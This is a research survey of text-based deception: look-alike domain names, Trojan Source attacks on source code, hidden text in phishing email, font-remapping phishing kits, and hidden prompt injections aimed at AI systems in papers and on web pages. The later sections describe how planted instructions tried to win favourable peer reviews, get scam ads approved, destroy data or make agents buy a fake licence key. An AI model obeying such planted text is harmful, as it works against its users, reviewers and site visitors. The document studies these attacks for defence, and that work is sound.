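By 2018 there were real attacks, but they were a small share of look-alike names. Liu and colleagues examined 100 of their 1,516 names by hand. A third did not work, 30 were for sale or "parked" (held by an owner who shows only advertisements), and one imitated the Chinese payment service Alipay. They identified 73 of the 1,516 as names that brands had registered to protect themselves. In the later study, by Suzuki and colleagues, 1,647 of the 3,280 names had a working web server. Of these, 693 were parked or for sale and 178 redirected visitors to the brand that the name resembled.

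The number of names identified as malicious depends on the list used. A community list with several years of entries contained 242 of the 3,280 names, Google's Safe Browsing list contained 13 and a list from the security company Symantec contained 8. The commercial lists have stricter entry conditions, so the larger figure may include mistakes. All three lists can also miss attacks. Suzuki and colleagues found 35 names, beyond those on the lists, that redirected visitors to malicious sites.

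The newest official figures come from ICANN (2026), which compared domain names with the block lists that security software uses, for October 2023 to September 2025. The lists contained 0.09% of IDNs and 0.47% of ASCII names. Of the IDNs on the lists, 98.98% were there for phishing. The listing rate was 0.26% for IDNs in Latin script and 0.04% for those in Chinese characters. Accented imitations of English names would fall in the Latin group, but ICANN did not count imitations separately, and a phishing site's name does not have to imitate another.

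CADE's *ICANN publishes Internationalized Domain Names Reputation Block List Analysis* reports on an earlier ICANN analysis, which found that reputation block lists included an average of 2,862 IDNs per quarter out of 1.5 million, or 0.19%, between late 2022 and late 2024. The later analysis, which found 0.09%, left out spam, the largest category in the earlier one, so the lower figure does not show that abuse halved.

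Attackers have a much larger supply of ordinary names. Interisle's *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market* (2026) found that by mid-May 2026 block lists contained 8.5 million of the nearly 85 million generic names registered in 2025. Many attackers use a brand's name without disguising it. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (2026) found 114,034 attack domains, 8.4% of its sample, that contained a brand name in plain letters. The researchers excluded common English words. Some of the matches will still be coincidences, but too few to explain the gap between more than a hundred thousand names and a few thousand.

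### Tests of the browsers

Liu and colleagues tested look-alike domain names in ten popular browsers on computers and phones. All except one handled some of the names safely, but six were still vulnerable to others. Firefox, for example, displayed an all-Cyrillic imitation of the Chinese site soso.com. In March 2018, Mozilla told Krebs on Security (2018) that its limits on mixing scripts had "solved almost all IDN spoofing problems".

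A larger test contradicted this. In *Assessing Browser-level Defense against IDN-based Phishing*, Hu, Jan and colleagues (2021) tested Chrome, Firefox, Safari, Edge and Internet Explorer, plus the mobile versions of Chrome and Safari, in releases from January 2015 to April 2020. They gave each browser more than 9,000 test names and recorded whether it displayed Unicode or Punycode, so the results show actual behaviour, which may differ from the documentation. All the browsers had weaknesses. Newer versions were not always stricter, as Chrome had reversed some rules and again displayed look-alikes that it had previously hidden.

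The team designed the test names to probe the rules, so the failure rate among them doesn't measure how often users meet a failure. According to Punycoder, the researchers also tested 1,855 look-alikes that people had registered, which are more informative on that point. Chrome displayed Punycode for 64.1% of these, Safari for 9.7% and Firefox for 6.1%. Accents probably explain much of Firefox's low figure, since a rule against mixing scripts doesn't affect accented Latin letters. Mozilla's statement may therefore have been roughly true of Cyrillic letters inside English names but badly wrong about look-alikes as a whole.

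Hu and colleagues also tested users and found that the look-alike domain names that got past browsers were still highly deceptive to them.

Browser rules have changed since April 2020. Edge adopted Chrome's policy when it moved to the same underlying software that year. According to Punycoder, Firefox's current code checks for confusable letters and digits and for the context of combining marks, and some of these checks depend on the top-level domain. A Mozilla report about marks placed over letters such as i and l, open since 2018, was closed around 2022. Safari checks scripts and look-alike characters, with exceptions for particular top-level domains. The percentages from 2021 therefore describe old versions, and only a repeat of the test would show whether the current rules do much better on the same 1,855 names.

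### From lookups to victims

None of these counts measures how many people a look-alike deceived. In the Washington study, none of the 828 computers observed visited a look-alike. This study is the only one of the three based on a known group of users, but the group was small and consisted largely of computer scientists, and the observation lasted nine days.

Later researchers used records of lookups, the requests that software makes to find the server behind a domain name. Suzuki and colleagues found 615,447 lookups for one imitation of gmail.com, a phishing site that was still active in September 2019 and sent visitors to different pages depending on their browser. The true number must be higher, because the records come from only a sample of servers. Lookup records don't show how many people typed in a password. In Liu and colleagues' sample, the three look-alikes with the most lookups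 were all parked.

Nadler (2020), in *Watch Your Step*, studied lookups of look-alike domain names at the internet company Akamai. According to Punycoder's report of the results, 29,071 devices looked up at least one of 6,670 such names in 32 days. Most devices made only a few requests, which Nadler took as a sign that people had followed phishing links by accident. That is plausible, but security software that inspects links can also produce lookups.

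How much the defences contributed to the low numbers is also unclear. Ullrich (2025), in *Getting a Better Handle on International Domain Names and Punycode*, suggests that IDNs are probably less of a problem than some people claim because popular browsers are selective about displaying them. Attackers may also have had little need for IDNs because plain letters work so well. Holgers and colleagues saw a preference for Latin look-alikes in 2006, but Internet Explorer did not yet support IDNs, so their data can't separate the two explanations. They expected attacks to increase as IDNs spread, but that spread has stalled. EURid's *IDN Market Report* (2025) found that in 2024 the median change in registrations was −0.9% for national top-level domains and −5.5% for generic ones.

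### Moving the defences to a web page or PDF

However much the domain defences helped, they could work because domain names have some unusual properties. A web page or PDF from an unknown source has few of these properties.

Domain names are short, so Holgers and colleagues could use the Unicode Consortium's list to check all 3,456 possible imitations of paypal.com and all 48,552 of microsoft.com. For the phrase "Microsoft Corporation", they calculated more than 32 trillion. A skeleton avoids the need to list every imitation, so length alone does not prevent a comparison. But the strict character rules that suit a short name would reject many legitimate documents. Software can still apply all the same checks to the domain names in links inside a page or PDF.

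Someone has to approve a domain name before it works, so a registry can refuse look-alikes, although approval is often careless, as the ten registrations through GoDaddy show. Web pages and PDFs don't need approval before someone puts them online or emails them. The nearest equivalent is an organisation, such as a journal or an employer, that can set conditions for documents submitted through its own portal, but those conditions protect only its own readers.

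Chrome can check for look-alikes against a list of 500 popular domains because an imitation is only worth making if people know the original. A fraudulent page that copies a known one, such as a bank's login page, can also be compared with its original. But most pages have no original on any list, and an instruction planted in a report for an AI system to follow need not resemble anything the reader has seen before. Lists of approved sources, which a later section covers, can be used to check where a document came from but not what it says.

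Browsers can also display a domain name safely as Punycode, because two different names never share the same Punycode and showing it doesn't break the link. The closest counterpart for a page or PDF is to show the stored text in an ordinary font. This would reveal an altered font to a person who looked, but it would also spoil legitimate documents that use special fonts for symbols or logos. It would not help when an AI system reads a document that no person opens.

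Another advantage is that the browser chooses the font for its address bar, and a site's owner can't change it. Zheng's imitation was indistinguishable from the original because of the font Chrome and Firefox used. In 2005 Johanson noticed that two smaller browsers drew the foreign letter in a different font, which made the trick easier to see. Browser makers can therefore work out in advance which characters will look alike, and can even choose a font that makes them look different. They lose this advantage with a web page or PDF, whose author can supply the font.

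## An audit of source code tools and what was repaired

Source code does not specify a font, so an attacker can deceive its reader only through the characters, as in a browser's address bar. But code can run to thousands of lines and contain comments in any language, and one misread line can end up in software that millions of people install.

A compiler and a human reviewer have to interpret source code the same way. The compiler, which translates code into something a computer can run, works from the stored characters, while the reviewer works from the display. Many projects accept changes from strangers and rely mainly on review to keep out malicious ones. Boucher and Anderson's *Trojan Source*, made public in 2021 and presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2023, showed that the compiler and the reviewer can read different programs in the same file.

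### Two ways to mislead a reviewer

One kind of attack uses the reordering characters that control the layout of Hebrew and Arabic. Most programming languages accept these characters inside comments, which are notes the compiler skips, and inside strings, which are text the program handles as data. Ordinary display software doesn't track where a comment or string ends, so the characters can also reorder how the code beside it is displayed. In one of Boucher and Anderson's examples, the reviewer sees a check that lets only administrators continue. The compiler reads the check as part of a comment, so the program treats an ordinary user as an administrator. In another, a line that deducts money from a bank account appears to run, but the function ends before reaching it.

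The other kind uses confusables in identifiers, the names of functions and variables. Boucher and Anderson wrote two functions whose names both looked like sayHello, one with a Latin H and one with a Cyrillic letter of the same shape. The compiler treats these as different names, so a call that appears to run the familiar function can run the impostor instead. They note that an impostor of a password function could leak the password and then return the correct result.

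They also tried invisible characters in function names, with little success, because nearly all the compilers rejected them.

### Results of the tests

The reordering attack worked in all twelve languages Boucher and Anderson tested, including C, Java, JavaScript, Python, Rust and SQL. Only Solidity, a language for programs on the Ethereum blockchain, had any defence, and it blocked only some reordering characters.

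The confusable names worked in ten of the twelve, though the result could depend on the compiler. The GCC compiler stopped with an error on the C and C++ programs, while Apple's clang accepted them. Rust's compiler also accepted the program, but warned that the name contained confusable letters and suggested checking it.

In October 2021 they also tested ten code editors and three code-hosting websites on up to three operating systems. Six of the editors displayed the reordered code deceptively on at least one system, and GitHub, Bitbucket and GitLab did so in most browsers. The others made the reordering visible, for example by showing the control characters. Every editor and all three websites displayed the look-alike function names convincingly.

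These figures describe old versions of popular products, and they come from tests of software, not reviewers. Some editors coloured the altered lines oddly. Boucher and Anderson expected most developers to overlook this, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

GitHub looked for earlier attacks by searching more than a billion commits (recorded changes to code) from January to mid-October 2021. It searched for comments and strings in which a reordering character had no matching character to end its effect. It found 7,444 cases, of which 98.8% were false positives, such as badly formed text in languages written from right to left. The rest included deliberately obscured JavaScript and tools for disguising file names. Two were experiments by organisations that had received the researchers' confidential warning and were trying out the attack in public. Rust's developers searched every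 package ever submitted to their public registry and found no attacks.

The GitHub search pattern matched fewer than one commit in 100,000, so a warning based on it would seldom interrupt anyone, even though 98.8% of the matches were false positives. The search did not cover confusable names, so it does not show how common those were.

### How suppliers replied

Boucher and Anderson gave suppliers 99 days to prepare before they published. They contacted 19 companies and organisations, all of which confirmed receipt, and nine committed to releasing a patch. *Talking Trojan* (2022), a study of this disclosure, treats it as a natural experiment because Boucher and Anderson reported the same flaw to both companies and nonprofits, including firms that handled reports themselves and firms that outsourced the work. Boucher's doctoral thesis, *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply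 chains* (2024), describes the replies in detail.

Outsourced reporting services often answered within hours but closed many reports as harmless, apparently because the attack matched no familiar type. Asking for a full-time employee of the client company to look at the report usually got it taken seriously. Eleven of the 19 suppliers offered rewards for reports of flaws, and five of them paid a total of $11,232.

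Rewards for reporting flaws can also hinder a coordinated repair. CERT/CC, a US centre, helps researchers warn many suppliers at once and gives everyone one place to discuss a flaw, but companies typically pay nothing for reports that arrive through it. A researcher who wants the money therefore has a reason to report separately to the companies that pay and tell the others later. *Talking Trojan* (2022), a summary of the study on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, calls this misalignment potentially dangerous.

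Either the language or the editor can block the attack, so the developers of each could leave the job to the other. Oracle, which maintains Java, replied that the report was "not about a bug in Java as such" and that the Java team doesn't provide review tools. The developers of Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, objected that Node.js reads code as the program runs, so a false alarm could stop a working service. They advised users to scan their code beforehand. Python's developers said they might act in a later version, and the Go and C# teams made no commitment.

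Boucher and Anderson wanted compilers to act because that would protect everyone who uses the language, whatever their editor. But Oracle's position has some support from the Unicode Consortium. In *Unicode Source Code Handling*, Leroy and Davis (2024) argue that visual deception matters only for code that people read, and that a compiler processing machine-written code shouldn't have to apply complicated rules against it. Since a compiler warning may come after a reviewer has approved the change, it is sensible to check both in the compiler and where people read the code, as Boucher also recommends for critical projects.

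The makers of machine-learning systems did much less. Boucher and colleagues had already told several of them that similar tricks could mislead translation systems and filters for abusive text. More than two years later, Boucher found virtually no changes, except that Google Translate now handled look-alikes and invisible characters, though not reordering. Boucher suggests this is because retraining a large model is expensive, machine-learning teams are less used to issuing urgent repairs, and they and the security teams may each expect the other to act.

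### Warnings, notices and a new standard

Most of the suppliers that acted revealed the suspicious characters or warned about them. The table shows the main repairs Boucher describes and how two compilers previously handled look-alikes.

| Tool | Reordering characters | Look-alike letters |
|---|---|---|
| Rust compiler | Flags them by default | Already warned before 2021 |
| GCC compiler | Warns of suspected misuse by default | Tested version rejected them in names |
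| clang compiler | Checks in a separate tool, clang-tidy | Checks in the same tool |
| GitHub | Banner, marked line and optional display of code points | No defence |
| Bitbucket | Shows code points | No defence |
| GitLab | Shows a symbol underlined in red | Highlights suspects in red |
| Visual Studio Code | Shows code points in red | Draws a box around suspects |

The clang checks help only programmers who run a separate tool, because clang's developers kept them out of the compiler to avoid slowing it down. The developers of Julia, a language for scientific computing, went further than most. They were not among those warned in advance, but after publication they banned reordering characters without a matching end from comments and strings. GitHub is typical of the milder approach. In its *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text*, it tells readers that the file may be interpreted differently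 from the way it appears, and leaves the decision to them.

Rust had the most developed defence against confusable names. *Avoiding Source Code Spoofing* (Davis, Leroy and colleagues, 2022) describes three checks in the Rust compiler. It warns when two names in the same library look alike, with an exception for ordinary English characters such as 0 and O. It warns when all of a library's letters from one script could pass for letters of another script already in use there. It also warns about characters that the Unicode Consortium's security profile restricts.

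Few other tools had gone that far. Davis and colleagues concluded that the Consortium could not expect compiler developers to find its general security documents and work out how they apply to code. They also pointed out that the reordering characters had been in Unicode and documented since 1991. Boucher and Anderson had listed the flaws in the public vulnerability catalogue as flaws in the Unicode standard itself, and one aim of the proposal was to get the wording of those entries corrected.

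A working group started in 2022 and produced UTS #55, a standard which Leroy and Davis edited. Davis reported that the Consortium retired the group in September 2023, once its main task was complete. UTS #55 concentrates on how editors display code, whereas Boucher and Anderson concentrated on dangerous characters. Under the standard, an editor should treat each name, comment or string as a block and keep the blocks in order, so that reordering inside one can't move the code beside it. This removes the deception without removing any characters. Microsoft's Visual Studio already kept the parts of a line in order this way.

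An editor can do this only if it can parse the programming language, and people also read code in emails and terminals, which can't. For these cases, UTS #55 describes a conversion that removes unnecessary direction marks from the file and inserts the ones needed to display it correctly. Project maintainers can require every contribution to go through it.

The working group also addressed inconsistent handling of line endings. Unicode has several characters that end a line, and some languages recognise only a few of them. A reviewer may therefore see a comment with a safety check on the line below, while the compiler treats both as one comment, so the check never runs. The remedy is for languages and editors to recognise the same line endings.

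UTS #55 applies the skeleton comparison from UTS #39 to find confusable names in a file, a project or the part of a program where the names are visible. The names are compared with each other, so the check needs no separate reference list. Leroy and Davis note that Rust does not use the direction-aware version of the comparison and so misses some confusable names that mix Latin letters, Hebrew letters and digits.

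### The cost of forbidding characters

Boucher and Anderson described a complete ban on characters that reorder text in code as the simplest defence. A ban would have little effect on people who write in English, but Hebrew and Arabic speakers would lose a way to make code readable. Leroy and Davis give the example of a line that prints an error message. When a programmer translates the message and a variable name into Hebrew, ordinary display software splits the message in two and shows the items after it in the wrong order. Direction characters can repair such a line.

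A ban would also be incomplete. Davis and colleagues show that a Hebrew variable name and a number next to it can trade places on the screen, even with no special characters present. In a subtraction, this makes the reader think the program is subtracting in the opposite order.

Boucher and Anderson recognised this drawback and preferred to ban only characters without a matching end. UTS #55 says that tools should not prohibit the characters but may usefully warn when their effect extends from one block of code into another. In practice the two rules would catch many of the same lines. The main difference is that a ban rejects the code, while a warning lets the programmer decide.

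Warnings also cause more trouble for some users than for others. GitLab and Visual Studio Code mark suspicious letters individually. Leroy and Davis call highlighting each character that resembles an ASCII one "ill-advised" because it produces too many false alarms in non-Latin scripts. They give no measured rate, but their reasoning is sound, since most Russian words contain at least one letter that could pass for a Latin one. People who write in such scripts would have to turn the warnings off.

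Those people are also the most likely to need them. A Russian programmer may want a name that combines "HTTP" with the Russian word for "response", type the first letter of the Russian word before switching keyboards, and leave a Latin O where a Cyrillic one belongs. The program then fails to compile, and the programmer can't see why because the two letters look the same. UTS #55 therefore recommends comparing whole names and checking for mixed scripts within each part of a name, so that "HTTP" followed by a Russian word triggers no warning.

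UTS #55 recommends that languages normalise names so that equivalent spellings are treated as identical, but introducing this rule into an existing language can change what old programs do. For example, if a programmer has encoded the é differently in the otherwise identical names of two counters, the program keeps the counters separate before the change but may treat them as one afterwards.

### Tests and incidents since 2025

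In the best-documented recent case, James Fuller, a contributor to the widely used data-transfer program curl, tested the project by submitting a large clean-up of its scripts in which one letter of a web address was a look-alike. According to *detecting malicious unicode* (2025), a post from the project, no human reviewer or automated check noticed, and the team learned of it only when Fuller explained it in a presentation. This was a single trial, but it provides direct evidence about experienced reviewers, which the 2021 audit did not.

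GitHub's comparison view marked the line as changed, but readers could not see what was different because the old and new letters looked identical. Gitea, a rival code host, marked a similar change as unusual. GitHub told the project on the day of the post that it was working on a fix.

The curl team added an automatic check that allows only ASCII characters in most files, with a short list of exceptions, and rewrote existing test files to comply. This strict allow-list should stop any look-alike from outside ASCII in the files it covers, including ones that nobody has catalogued. It is practical for curl because nearly all of the project's files were already plain English text and code. A project with comments in Hindi would have to give them up to adopt the same rule.

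GitHub's 2021 banner covered reordering characters, but Boucher found no defence on GitHub against invisible ones. Earlier in May 2025, GitHub (2025) began showing a warning on files that contain hidden Unicode text, which it said could be misinterpreted "especially by AI". The notice refers readers to *Rules File Backdoor*, a report by Pillar Security. Rules files give a coding assistant standing instructions for a project, so a hidden sentence in one could influence the assistant's later work without any compiler reading it.

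Evidence of real attacks with invisible characters is weaker. *Attackers use invisible Unicode characters to hide malicious code in GitHub repositories*, a brief news summary by joozio, describes attackers hiding malicious JavaScript in private-use characters that display as blank space. A second-hand summary can't establish how many projects were affected or what exposed the attack. The method would be easy to look for, since Davis and colleagues proposed that checking tools disallow private-use characters, among other characters, directly in code.

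Malicious editor extensions do reach users. In *Pretty Themes, Hidden Loaders*, Boychenko (2026) reported two malicious colour themes for Visual Studio Code with thousands of installations. The security company Socket linked the themes to GlassWorm, a group of extensions. The installations show how far a malicious extension can spread through official marketplaces, but they don't measure attacks with invisible characters, because an extension can hide its purpose in many other ways.

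### From source code to web pages

Some of these repairs would also work for an AI system that reads web pages, because software can reveal or count reordering and invisible characters in any text. Deciding which of these characters are wrong is harder outside code. The grammar of a programming language marks where a comment ends, so a tool can establish that a reordering character in a comment affects the code outside it, but an ordinary paragraph has no such boundaries. Davis and colleagues state that rules requiring programmers to replace these characters with visible codes must not apply to plain text or to markdown, a simple document format, because people need the characters there to display their languages properly.

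Instruction files for coding assistants fall between the two. They control what software does, as code does, but people often write them as ordinary sentences in markdown. A team that writes its instructions in English could still apply curl's rule to them, but not to the web pages the assistant looks up, whose authors have no reason to comply.

Code also goes through a build step, where a tool can reject a file before anything runs. An AI system could run a similar check after extracting a page's text and before passing it to the model, but rejecting the page may leave the user's question unanswered. A high rate of false alarms would therefore do more harm than in a code project, where the author can correct the file and resubmit it.

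The warnings on code-hosting sites are also designed for people viewing the page. GitHub shows its banners on its website, so an agent that receives only the raw text of a file gets the hidden characters without the banner. A warning about hidden Unicode would not have helped with the instruction that Nakibly and Babo found on the Gemini CLI project's page, because the instruction was written in ordinary characters.

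None of the repairs deals with altered fonts. Leroy and Davis suggest that an editor could use look-alike data made for its own font, so that it doesn't warn about an I and an l that the font draws differently. This requires knowing the font in advance, so it would not work for a web page or PDF that includes its own font.

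## Attacks found in use: email, phishing pages and the live web

An email or web page, unlike source code, lets its author choose how the text looks as well as which characters it contains. Criminals have used this against automated filters for years, and since 2025 researchers have found many hidden instructions for AI systems in papers and web pages. Most of the evidence comes from security companies describing what they caught. It includes a lot of ordinary hidden text and two well-documented phishing operations that used altered fonts, but no case of an altered font hiding an instruction to an AI system.

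### Email: one text for the filter, another for the reader

In 2018 the security company Avanan found phishing emails that were getting past the filters in Microsoft's Office 365. According to SecurityWeek's *Phishers Use ‘ZeroFont’ Technique to Bypass Office 365 Protections*, one of those filters analysed the wording of each message and flagged any that mentioned Microsoft but came from an unrelated domain, or that asked about passwords or payments. The attackers inserted extra letters in font size zero into the words this filter looked for. Readers could not see these letters, but the filter read them and so did not find the name "Microsoft".

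Avanan called the technique ZeroFont, but the font was normal and only the size setting was unusual. PortSwigger's *Age-old font-manipulation technique being used to bypass Office 365 security scans* describes it as an old way around spam filters that attackers had brought back.

Three years later Microsoft published its own tracking of such tricks. Attackers were breaking up keywords with normally invisible characters, including soft hyphens, which mark where a word may break across lines, and word joiners, which prevent a break. The use of both in email had risen steadily. Emails with zero-size text surged in June and July 2021, although Microsoft had been blocking such messages for many years. One July campaign posed as voicemail notices and used zero-size letters in both the message and the attachment.

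Microsoft released these figures as trends, without saying how many emails they were based on. It also pointed out that the characters and the size setting have legitimate uses, so its alerts depend on several suspicious signs appearing together.

By 2023 someone had used hidden text to deceive the reader. *A new spin on the ZeroFont phishing technique* (Kopriva, 2023) describes a fake job offer that began with a sentence in zero-size type claiming that a security product had scanned the message. The sentence was invisible in the open email, but Outlook showed it in the message list because the list displays the start of the stored text without its styling. A reader of the post replied that Disney+ hides preview text in its advertising emails in much the same way.

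The practice has continued. *Seasoning email threats with hidden text salting*, a January 2025 report from Cisco's threat research group, Talos, calls it "simple yet effective". Talos' fuller report, *Too salty to handle*, covers monitoring from March 2024 to July 2025. Attackers most often put the hidden material in the body of the email. It could be random letters inside brand names, whole irrelevant paragraphs or comments in the code. In one English-language phishing email, hidden French words caused Microsoft's software to misidentify the language.

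Cisco Talos also compared spam with legitimate mail, which few other reports do. The group searched about a month of emails for simple style settings that can hide content and found them far more often in spam. However, the sample consisted of emails that customers had reclassified, so it over-represents the filter's mistakes. Legitimate senders use the same settings to hide tracking images or to include separate layouts for phones and computers. A hidden element is therefore a useful clue for an email filter, but not enough on its own to classify a message as spam.

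The same trick can mislead a filter built on a language model. When Cisco Talos gave the complete code of a phishing email to GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI, the model correctly labelled it as a request for action. After a short hidden addition, the model labelled it as scheduling a meeting. This was a single constructed example with a model that is now old, but the trick worked for the reason Avanan described in 2018, which is that the software analysed text the recipient could not see.

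### Fonts that work as a cipher

In May 2018 the email security company Proofpoint first saw a phishing kit (a ready-made set of files for building a fraudulent site) that imitated a major American bank. Proofpoint's *Phishing template uses fake fonts to decode content and evade detection* explains that the page's stored text was meaningless, but the browser displayed a normal login page. Copying the visible words into a text file produced the meaningless text.

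Proofpoint's researchers found a phishing kit that imitated a bank and used its own remapped font to unscramble the page's text. The font acted as a substitution cipher, consistently displaying each stored letter as a different one. Phishing pages often store scrambled text, but they usually unscramble it with a script when the page opens, and the researchers found no such script here. The kit also drew the bank's logo from shapes in the page, which avoided a link to the bank's image file that the bank might have noticed.

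Proofpoint considered the use of a font new but the cipher weak, and wrote that automated systems could easily detect the page. That reasoning is sound, because a consistent substitution preserves word lengths and the pattern of repeated letters, so a program that attempts to decode the text can do so without examining the font. But Dawson, who led threat intelligence at Proofpoint, told the trade publication SC Media that the method could well get past many older security systems still in wide use. Dawson also expected that it might spread or become more effective, according to SC Media's *Phishing kit leverages web fonts to obfuscate source code*.

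The technique did reappear. *Phishing Campaign Leverages WOFF Obfuscation and Telegram Channels for Communication*, by Sapaden, Dalla and colleagues at the security company Mandiant, describes fake parcel-tracking pages that imitated the delivery company DHL and asked for credit card details. (WOFF is a common format for fonts on web pages.) The team still called the technique rare but had seen similar attacks on banks. They detected more than 100 addresses hosting the DHL pages between December 2020 and the report's publication.

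That figure is the largest published count of font remapping in real attacks, but it counts addresses, and several could belong to one site. The published examples include a domain with multiple pages. The team treated all the addresses as part of one campaign. The true number of pages may also have been higher, because the kit hid its page from visitors who looked like web crawlers or returned too often. The researchers found stolen card data in a Telegram channel that the attackers controlled, so the pages did deceive people, but they don't report how many people.

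In both operations, the visible text was harmful and the font kept it out of the stored text. Sapaden and colleagues explain that the attackers did this because many security products search a page's source for fixed patterns, which the stored text no longer matched. An AI system that extracted the stored text would have received only gibberish. Neither report describes the opposite use, in which the stored text contains an instruction.

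### Hidden prompts in research papers

In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that authors had hidden instructions in manuscripts on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers, often before formal publication. Reviewers sometimes ask an AI system to assess a paper, and the hidden instructions were meant to make that assessment favourable. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, repeated the search and found 18 such papers, one more than the newspaper had found.

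Ten of the 18 papers contained only a request for a positive review. Three contained a request that the system recommend acceptance, two contained both requests, and three contained an outline for the review to follow, with impressive strengths and trivial weaknesses. The authors had hidden the text with white lettering and tiny type. Seven papers contained exactly the same sentence, and Lin reads such repetition as a sign that authors had copied from one another.

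Lin found no examples on four other preprint sites or in published papers, but treats 18 as a minimum. The search could find only familiar phrases in public documents, so it would miss an instruction that an author added for the reviewers and removed before publication. The organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had reported hidden prompts among the papers accepted in 2025, so Murray ran the PhantomLint detector on all 3,257 that had not been withdrawn. It flagged three, all false alarms. Authors may have removed the prompts from their final versions, or the detector may have missed some.

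Some authors defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules. Lin is unconvinced, because a trap would work equally well with an instruction that did not benefit the author. In a 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), ICML said that hiding prompts to get a good review was scientific misconduct, but it accepted hidden prompts that only detect the use of AI. ICML now lists prompt injection, along with collusion, as a violation of peer-review integrity.

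ICML set such a trap for its 2026 conference. According to *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), the organisers hid an instruction in every submitted PDF to include two phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was below one in ten billion. They then checked the reviews by people who had agreed not to use AI and found 795 violations, about 1% of all the conference's reviews. They rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers were responsible for the violations.

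These reviews are the firmest evidence that hidden text in a document influences AI systems in ordinary use. The organisers checked each flagged review by hand, put the probability of even one false accusation at 0.0001, and were not selling a detector. In tests before the deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. The success rate in actual use is unknown, because nobody knows how many reviewers used AI and then edited the phrases out, or used a model that ignored the instruction. Lin's tests suggest that the wording of the request also matters, since the self-serving prompts had no effect when Lin explicitly asked a model for criticism.

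Another large conference, NeurIPS, adopted the method in 2026, and some reviewers noticed. *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Sören Auer saw some of the prompts because he sometimes converts PDFs to Word documents. He at first rejected a paper because the hidden text looked like cheating by its authors. The AI researcher Sara Atito found the same prompt in all four papers she was reviewing. This kind of concealment fails once a reader changes the format, but that may not matter much to the organisers, who mainly hoped to catch careless reviewers.

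### Instructions on live web pages

Several groups searched the public web for instructions to AI systems between late 2025 and mid-2026.

In December 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an unusually elaborate attack. A scam advertisement for "military" glasses contained 24 attempts to persuade an AI system to approve it. The page's author had labelled the attempts in the code and hidden them in many ways, including tiny and transparent text, encoded text, look-alike letters, invisible characters and characters that reorder text. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled an advertisement checker in real use.

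In 2026 the group followed this with a survey of the instructions that its systems had detected. It describes twelve cases and gives percentages for the rest, without a total. The most common aim, at 28.6%, was to make an AI system produce irrelevant output. Next came destroying data, at 14.2%, and getting past content moderation, at 9.5%. Other pages tried to trigger a payment, win praise for a business or promote a job candidate. (The charts give lower figures than the text for two categories, but the text's figures bring the totals closer to 100%.)

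Unit 42 found that the instructions were most often in visible text (37.8%), frequently in a page footer where few people look. Another 19.8% were in the attributes of HTML elements, which browsers don't normally display, and 16.9% were in elements that the page's styling stopped browsers from displaying. Unit 42 lists 22 techniques, including look-alike letters but not font remapping.

In April 2026, Google reported on a search for prompt injection in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Google searched for typical phrases, used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each match, and then reviewed the results by hand. Most early matches were articles about prompt injection. The genuine instructions were mainly pranks, attempts to keep AI systems away, guidance for summaries, and promotion of businesses. Google found a few attempts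 to steal data or delete files, most of them amateurish, and no significant use of the more advanced attacks that researchers had published in 2025.

Google also measured a 32% rise in malicious instructions between November 2025 and February 2026. Without the starting number, that could mean a handful of extra pages or thousands. The security company Forcepoint published similar findings that month. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither company found a sophisticated coordinated campaign, although Forcepoint saw the same wording on several domains and suspected their owners shared tools.

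The academic survey by Khodayari and colleagues gives the fullest counts. They confirmed 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages. Their categories overlap, because one instruction can have several aims:

| Aim | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly by making them produce garbage | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 |
| Exposing automated visitors | 3,096 |
| Overriding instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
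| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Extracting secrets | 13 |

Site operators had added about 78% of the instructions themselves, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. Of the pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier, 66% already contained an instruction then.

In July 2026, Zscaler, another security company, reported two criminal campaigns. Its *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a site that posed as documentation for programming software. The attackers put instructions outside the visible page and in metadata meant for search engines, telling AI agents to buy a three-dollar licence key to fix an error. The site offered human visitors the same worthless key. The other campaign used a site that imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and instructed AI systems to treat the fake site as the official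 one.

Zscaler then tested the sites on agents running 26 different models. Four models paid for the key, in a sandbox with no real money and no spending limit. Two models accepted the fake DeBank site under certain conditions, but none did when the researchers supplied the genuine site for comparison (also reported in Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). Zscaler calls the results "measurable real-world impact", which is too strong for a sandbox test. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but SC Media reports that none matched the small amount the site requested.

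### Whether any of the pages used altered fonts

None of these surveys reports a remapped font or describes a check for one, but Khodayari and colleagues' figures allow a rough upper limit on such cases. Their visibility test ignored the shapes a font draws, so any familiar instruction hidden by a font alone should be among those they recorded as visible.

Of the 4,608 instructions in displayable parts of a page, 1,669 had disappeared or were on pages that no longer loaded by the time of the test. Pages hid 2,703 of the remaining 2,939 by ordinary means and left 236 visible. At most those 236, or 8%, could have depended on an altered font, and the real number is probably much lower, since plain visible text is the obvious explanation for most of them. This limit covers only instructions in known wording, and it leaves out pages whose stored text is gibberish but which would display an instruction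 to an agent working from screenshots.

The surveys differ on how much of the text is visible. Unit 42's figure is 37.8%, while in the academic sample only 8% of the testable instructions in displayable parts of the page were visible, and a much smaller share of all instructions. The groups collected their pages differently, and half of the academic total came from headers that a server sends before the page, a category Unit 42 doesn't list. Khodayari and colleagues also counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, the usual minimum in accessibility guidelines, so some of their hidden text was probably just faint.

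### Counts without totals

The phishing kit Proofpoint reported and the emails Avanan reported show that attackers have used altered fonts and zero-size text. To estimate how common either method is, we need to know how many messages or pages the companies searched and how many of those used it. The company reports rarely give both numbers.

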